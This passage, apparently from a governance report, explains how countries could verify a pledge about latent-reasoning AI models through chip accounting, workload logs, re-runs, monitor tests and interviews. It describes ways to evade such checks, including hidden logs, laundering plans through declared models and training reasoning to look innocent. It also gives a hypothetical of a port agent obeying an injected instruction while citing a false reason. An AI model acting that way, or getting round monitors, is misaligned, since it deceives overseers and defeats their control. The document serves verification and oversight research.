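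| Mutually verified data centre | How well a monitor can read the model's reasoning | A proposal in 2025, though some chips already have useful security features |
| Interviews | What staff know about undeclared models or false records | Possible now, but unreliable alone |

### Declaring data centres and counting chips

Country A would first give country B a list of its data centres and the number of AI chips in each. B's inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to detect any being removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a less intrusive method, in which a chip exchanges signals with servers in known places. The response times show the maximum distance between the chip and each server. But anyone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake its location.

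The paper recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres, because advanced chips come from a narrow supply chain, while many small sites can work together as one large one. Harack and colleagues would use satellite images and intelligence work to check whether A's list was complete. They also warn that the most powerful consumer graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement would have to cover those cards or accept a gap.

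With a complete list, B would know where A could break the pledge, but not what A's chips were running.

### Logging workloads without revealing them

For each workload, such as a batch of requests to a model, country A would record the weights, code, settings, prompts and output. It would keep the record and give country B a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the record that doesn't reveal its contents. If A later produced the record, B could recalculate the string and compare it with the one it was given, so A couldn't change the record in the meantime without B noticing.

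A could still commit to a false record in the first place. Harack and colleagues propose two ways to prevent this:

- **Confidential computing.** A protected part of the chip vouches for the code it is running. Some leading AI chips already have this feature, though *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.
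- **Network hardware.** A device in the data centre's network makes commitments about all the traffic passing through it. The two countries could build this device together from older, simpler chips, or each could test it.

Harack and colleagues think countries could deploy hardware outside the AI chip after perhaps only several months of focused work, but they leave open how hard or expensive the network scheme would be at scale. Adding new features to AI chips would take several years. It would also be hard to prove that those features had no hidden purpose, because nobody can inspect a finished leading-edge chip's whole structure without destroying it. The countries could use confidential computing and network hardware together, so a forger would have to defeat both.

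A latent-reasoning model's internal states can stay on the chips, so a device on the cable leaving the building would record only ordinary prompts and text. To let B check for latent reasoning, the log must therefore also commit A to the model's weights and code. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip, could check these more directly by saving snapshots of the chip's memory and comparing them with the declared workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

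The same paper favours limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast internal links but an outside connection only fast enough for text. This would obstruct a large training run spread across many groups, but it wouldn't enforce the example pledge, because a latent-reasoning model could do all its reasoning inside one group. A very tight limit might discourage agents in different groups from exchanging internal states, because a state of 8,192 two-byte numbers takes 16,384 bytes, compared with about four for a token.

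### Re-running a random sample

B could test the log without receiving A's model:

1. A hands over all its commitments for the month.
2. The two countries jointly generate a random number that neither can predict, and use it to choose 300 workloads.
3. A loads the full records of those workloads onto equipment that both countries trust. The equipment checks each record against its commitment.
4. The equipment runs the model again with the same prompts, settings and random seed, and compares the new text with the logged text.
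5. A program calculates the model's opaque serial depth from its code.
6. B receives only a pass or fail for each workload.

Small rounding differences between machines can change a token, so the countries would have to agree on how close a match must be. A loose tolerance would let some cheating go undetected.

A match is good evidence that the declared model, running the declared code, produced the declared text. This is close to what the example pledge requires, because the depth depends on code that the program has just examined. If A served answers from a latent-reasoning model but logged an ordinary model's code, the texts would usually differ.

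Reproducing a model's output by re-running it doesn't show that the text reflects the model's reasoning. Suppose an AI agent at a port releases a container because of an instruction hidden in a shipping document, but cites the container's tidy paperwork as the reason. A re-run with the same seed would produce the same decision and explanation, so the check would pass even though the explanation was false. It would also pass if A had trained the model to make its CoT look innocent. Re-running can therefore support a promise about the model's architecture, but not one about the faithfulness of its CoT.

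A might eventually be able to use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model produced an output, without revealing the model or requiring a second run. Ansari finds that such proofs cost orders of magnitude too much for commercial use with frontier models, and places the technique among those roughly five to ten years from readiness.

### What a sample of 300 can miss

The formula for sampling grader inputs also applies to logged workloads. If 1% of them break the rule, the chance that 300 random checks include at least one violation is:

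1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

If country B checks 300 randomly chosen workloads from the log and 1% of all the workloads break the rule, B has about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation, whether the log contains a hundred thousand workloads or ten million. If only 0.1% break the rule, the chance drops to 26%, and B would need about 3,000 checks to get back to 95%.

The calculation assumes that the check detects every violation it examines. If it misses half of them, the chance of finding at least one among 300 workloads is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78%. A could also combine a month of forbidden activity into one large workload, which a random draw would probably miss. To make selecting it more likely, B should weight each workload's chance of selection by the chip time it used.

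None of this helps if A leaves the violations out of the log. Suppose A runs a million workloads, 10,000 of which break the pledge, and logs only the other 990,000. B would then find no violations even if it re-ran every logged workload.

B therefore has to account for the chips as well as the log. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The Verifier confirms the declared work, then asks whether the remaining chip time would be enough for a violation. Here is an invented example for a data centre with 10,000 chips over 30 days:

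| Use of the chips | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total available | 7,200,000 |
| Logged workloads that B accepts | 6,900,000 |
| Confirmed idle time and repairs | 200,000 |
| Unexplained | 100,000 |

The unexplained 1.4% of the time equals about 139 chips running all month, slightly more than the group of 128 in the bandwidth example. That would be far too little for a large training run, but A might well be able to run a finished latent-reasoning model on it. B would therefore need a much smaller unexplained remainder to verify a deployment pledge than to verify a limit on training, and rounding errors or disputed repairs could easily exceed that smaller amount.

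Undeclared chips would not appear in this table. A could also use a hidden latent-reasoning model to work out a plan, then paste the plan into a declared model's prompt and ask for a readable explanation. The logged run would be genuine and would pass every check. The only clue would be a prompt containing a plan that no logged work had produced.

Harack and colleagues list the difficulty of proving a negative among the main challenges of AI verification. Country B needs only one good example to establish that country A has broken its commitment, but A can show that it has no forbidden model only by accounting for nearly every chip it could have used.

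### Testing a rival's model in a shared data centre

To learn whether a monitor can read A's model, B would have to test the model on cases that A hasn't seen. The two countries could do this in a mutually verified data centre, which they would build, maintain and secure together. A would supply the weights and B the tests, and neither would see the other's material. The equipment would check the weights against A's logged commitments, so that A couldn't submit a more readable model than the one it uses. It would then run the tests and release only the results.

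B's tests could follow the sample clause for a domestic rule. A would worry that B had written test code to smuggle out A's weights. The countries could limit any leak by capping the number of tests and releasing only a whole-number detection rate from 0 to 100 for each, which carries fewer than seven bits of information. Harack and colleagues also suggest developing "meta-evaluations" to show that secret test code does what its owner claims, though they accept that these may never be perfect.

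This secrecy makes a bad score harder to interpret, because nobody could read the cases the monitor missed without exposing A's reasoning or B's tests. The countries could let a small joint team examine a few cases when automated checks gave an unclear result. Harack and colleagues treat whether such human judgment is needed as a political choice for the parties.

Countries would also have to agree on where to put the data centre, because the host could seize the equipment or shut it down in a crisis. They need stronger security than ordinary customers. Ansari estimates that attested inference in secure enclaves (protected areas of a chip) is two to three years away, because none of the four major providers surveyed offered it through its model interface. Even then, Ansari considers it only a partial defence against a state that might compromise the system used to verify the enclave.

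### Interviewing the rival's staff

Inspectors could ask A's engineers the same questions about architecture that a domestic evaluator would, and whether any model runs outside the logged systems. They wouldn't need to see the weights, and a well-placed engineer might tell them about an undeclared data centre, which no sample could reveal.

Harack and colleagues are more cautious about such interviews than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They think countries could set up staff-based checks comparatively quickly, but that an agreement shouldn't rely mainly on them because they are unreliable and pose security risks. That caution seems right for rival states, because a government can coach its engineers, choose which ones attend or threaten their families. It may also suspect the interviewers of recruiting spies.

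Interviews would be most useful for deciding where to look next. If two engineers independently mentioned a cluster missing from A's list, B could request an inspection there. B would learn very little if every engineer interviewed denied that an unlisted cluster existed.

### How Ansari rates the chain of thought as a verification target

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy rates 20 ways to govern AI models in use. It gives making the chain of thought available for inspection the highest readiness rating, "currently deployable", because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered some form of access in May 2026. This is a low bar, since OpenAI offered summaries and Google's programming interface offered only a cryptographic signature. A signature can show that nobody has altered a piece of reasoning, but it doesn't let a monitor read that reasoning.

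A second rater put the mechanism one step lower, at "near-term", citing the difference between exposing reasoning and being able to trust it. Ansari kept the higher rating, treating trustworthiness as a matter of how well the mechanism works, not whether it is available.

Ansari assesses each mechanism against four possible adversaries (the developer, the company or state running the model, the user, and someone who retrains the model), each at three levels of capability. CoT monitorability is adequate in two of the 12 combinations, partial in five and inadequate in five. The two adequate cases are users of low and medium capability, whose attempts to misuse a model often show up in its reasoning. Whoever runs the model can switch off access to the reasoning, and someone who retrains it can make the reasoning less legible. Even if the reasoning is accessible and legible, it may not accurately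 reflect how the model reached its answer.

Ansari rates 17 of 20 mechanisms, including CoT monitorability, inadequate against a state running its own models. The other three (secure enclaves, signed records of a model's tool use, and limits on usage) get only partial ratings. Ansari therefore gives CoT monitorability a supporting role in agreements between countries. The five central mechanisms are secure enclaves, signed records of tool use, reports of capability evaluations, monitoring of where models run, and restrictions on where they run. CoT monitorability is central only to industry self-regulation, because companies can agree to show their models' reasoning without waiting for a law.

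Ansari assigned the adversary and treaty ratings alone, and the second rater checked only seven of the 20 readiness ratings. The rating for state adversaries assumes that a state can run models outside the commercial platforms that apply the controls. Inspectors and shared hardware would make that harder, so the rating applies only to access to reasoning without such additional checks. A treaty's main duty would still be easier to verify if it concerned the model's code and depth, with monitorability tests as additional evidence.

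### What arms control suggests about intrusive checks

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, a national-security publication, both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. Each inspection would have given some assurance, but also an opportunity for spying. The treaty signed later that year still allowed underground tests.

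The essay draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare partly because the access that reassures one side can expose the other's military weaknesses. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare missile silos, which are large, fixed and easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. An AI data centre resembles a silo because its building and power supply are visible, but it also resembles a fermenter because the same chips may serve a commercial chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day.

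A country checking the example pledge could learn more than whether its rival had complied. Chip counts would help it estimate how quickly the rival could mobilise computing power for a war, and logs could show when the rival's laboratories were busiest. The depth of a model would also reveal part of a valuable design.

One reply is that technology can provide more assurance with less intrusion. Harack and colleagues describe an ideal system that would show whether every computation followed the rules and reveal nothing else. They don't expect any real system to achieve this, but they think their proposals could come reasonably close.

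The War on the Rocks essay agrees that technology can make inspections less intrusive, but warns that better analysis also extracts more secrets from the same data. If B received a pass or fail for each new version of A's model, it would learn how often A updated its models. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, the timing of the updates might reveal A's plans. B could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. The essay therefore calls for "filterability", meaning that a system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected country check what the other side collected, kept and disclosed. According to the essay, nobody has yet proven that this is possible for advanced AI computing against a hostile state.

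Countries could reduce the exposure, though this wouldn't solve the whole problem. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, and note that countries can negotiate how long to wait before checking a workload. Waiting would protect current work but give a cheating country more time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by contrast, suggests that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready. This could bring an agreement forward by years, but it would create the exposure that the arms-control argument warns about.

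How much checking countries need also depends on how much a secret violation would harm them. Harack and colleagues note that governments refused to conclude the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had worked out how to verify compliance, which took decades. But they accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification protocol, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them.

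How much checking country B would require of country A's pledge about latent reasoning depends largely on the monitorability tax. If the tax is small, B could accept fewer checks. If latent reasoning offered a large and lasting advantage, B would demand far more access just when A had the most to hide. A country that expected to win such an advantage might refuse to join at all, and better verification technology wouldn't give it a reason to join.

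Other countries would also have to take part, because A could run its model on chips abroad. Ansari thinks arms control is a poor guide to this part of the problem, since running models involves huge numbers of small transactions rather than a few large facilities. International rules against money laundering may be a closer comparison. Banks in more than 200 jurisdictions identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and Ansari argues that the system copes with evasion only because governments have built institutions to coordinate it. Cloud companies could similarly identify who runs large models on their chips, but these checks would miss a secret model that a government runs in its own data centre.
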